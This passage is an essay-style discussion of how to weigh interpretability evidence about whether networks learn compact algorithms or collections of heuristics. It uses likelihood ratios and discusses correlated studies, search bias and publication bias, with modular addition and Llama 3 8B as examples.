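Evidence can count against a claim without refuting it. How much it counts depends on the likelihood ratio, which here is the probability of the evidence if the claim is false divided by its probability if the claim is true. Suppose, as an invented example, that current tools would report a bag of heuristics for 60% of networks that have learned a short program and for 90% of those that haven't. The likelihood ratio is then 90/60 = 1.5 against a short program. Someone who thought a short program was 50% likely should lower that to 40% after one such report.

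Four independent reports would multiply the odds against the hypothesis by 1.5 four times, a factor of about 5, and lower its probability to roughly 16%. But real studies are rarely this independent. Nikankin et al. and Naganna et al. both examined Llama 3 8B and labelled neurons with the same matching method and threshold. If that method labels fragments of a larger procedure as separate rules, both studies will contain the same error.

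The tools can weaken the evidence further. *The Heuristics Hypothesis* warns of a streetlight effect, the tendency to search where searching is easy. Simple rules are easier to recover from a network than complicated data structures, so researchers will find more of them even if both are common. A program that compares single neurons with a fixed list of rules can't recognize a procedure spread over hundreds of neurons. If the program reports rules whatever the network has learned, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the report isn't evidence either way.

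Publication probably biases the evidence in the other direction. A clean algorithm in a toy network is usually easier to publish than months of failed attempts to decode a network. Readers can correct for this when researchers report how often they succeeded. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and Zhong and colleagues found that only a minority of their networks arranged numbers in clean circles. Without such figures, readers can't tell whether a clean result came from half of all attempts or one in fifty.

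Searching for simple rules may make large models look more like bags of heuristics than they really are, and publishing the tidiest toy networks may make small ones look too algorithmic. Together, these biases could exaggerate the contrast between large and small networks, which is one of the main reasons to think modular addition is a poor guide to language models. Testing many tasks in the same way and reporting all the results reduces both biases. Khandelwal and Pavlick came closer to this with their 18 two-step tasks.
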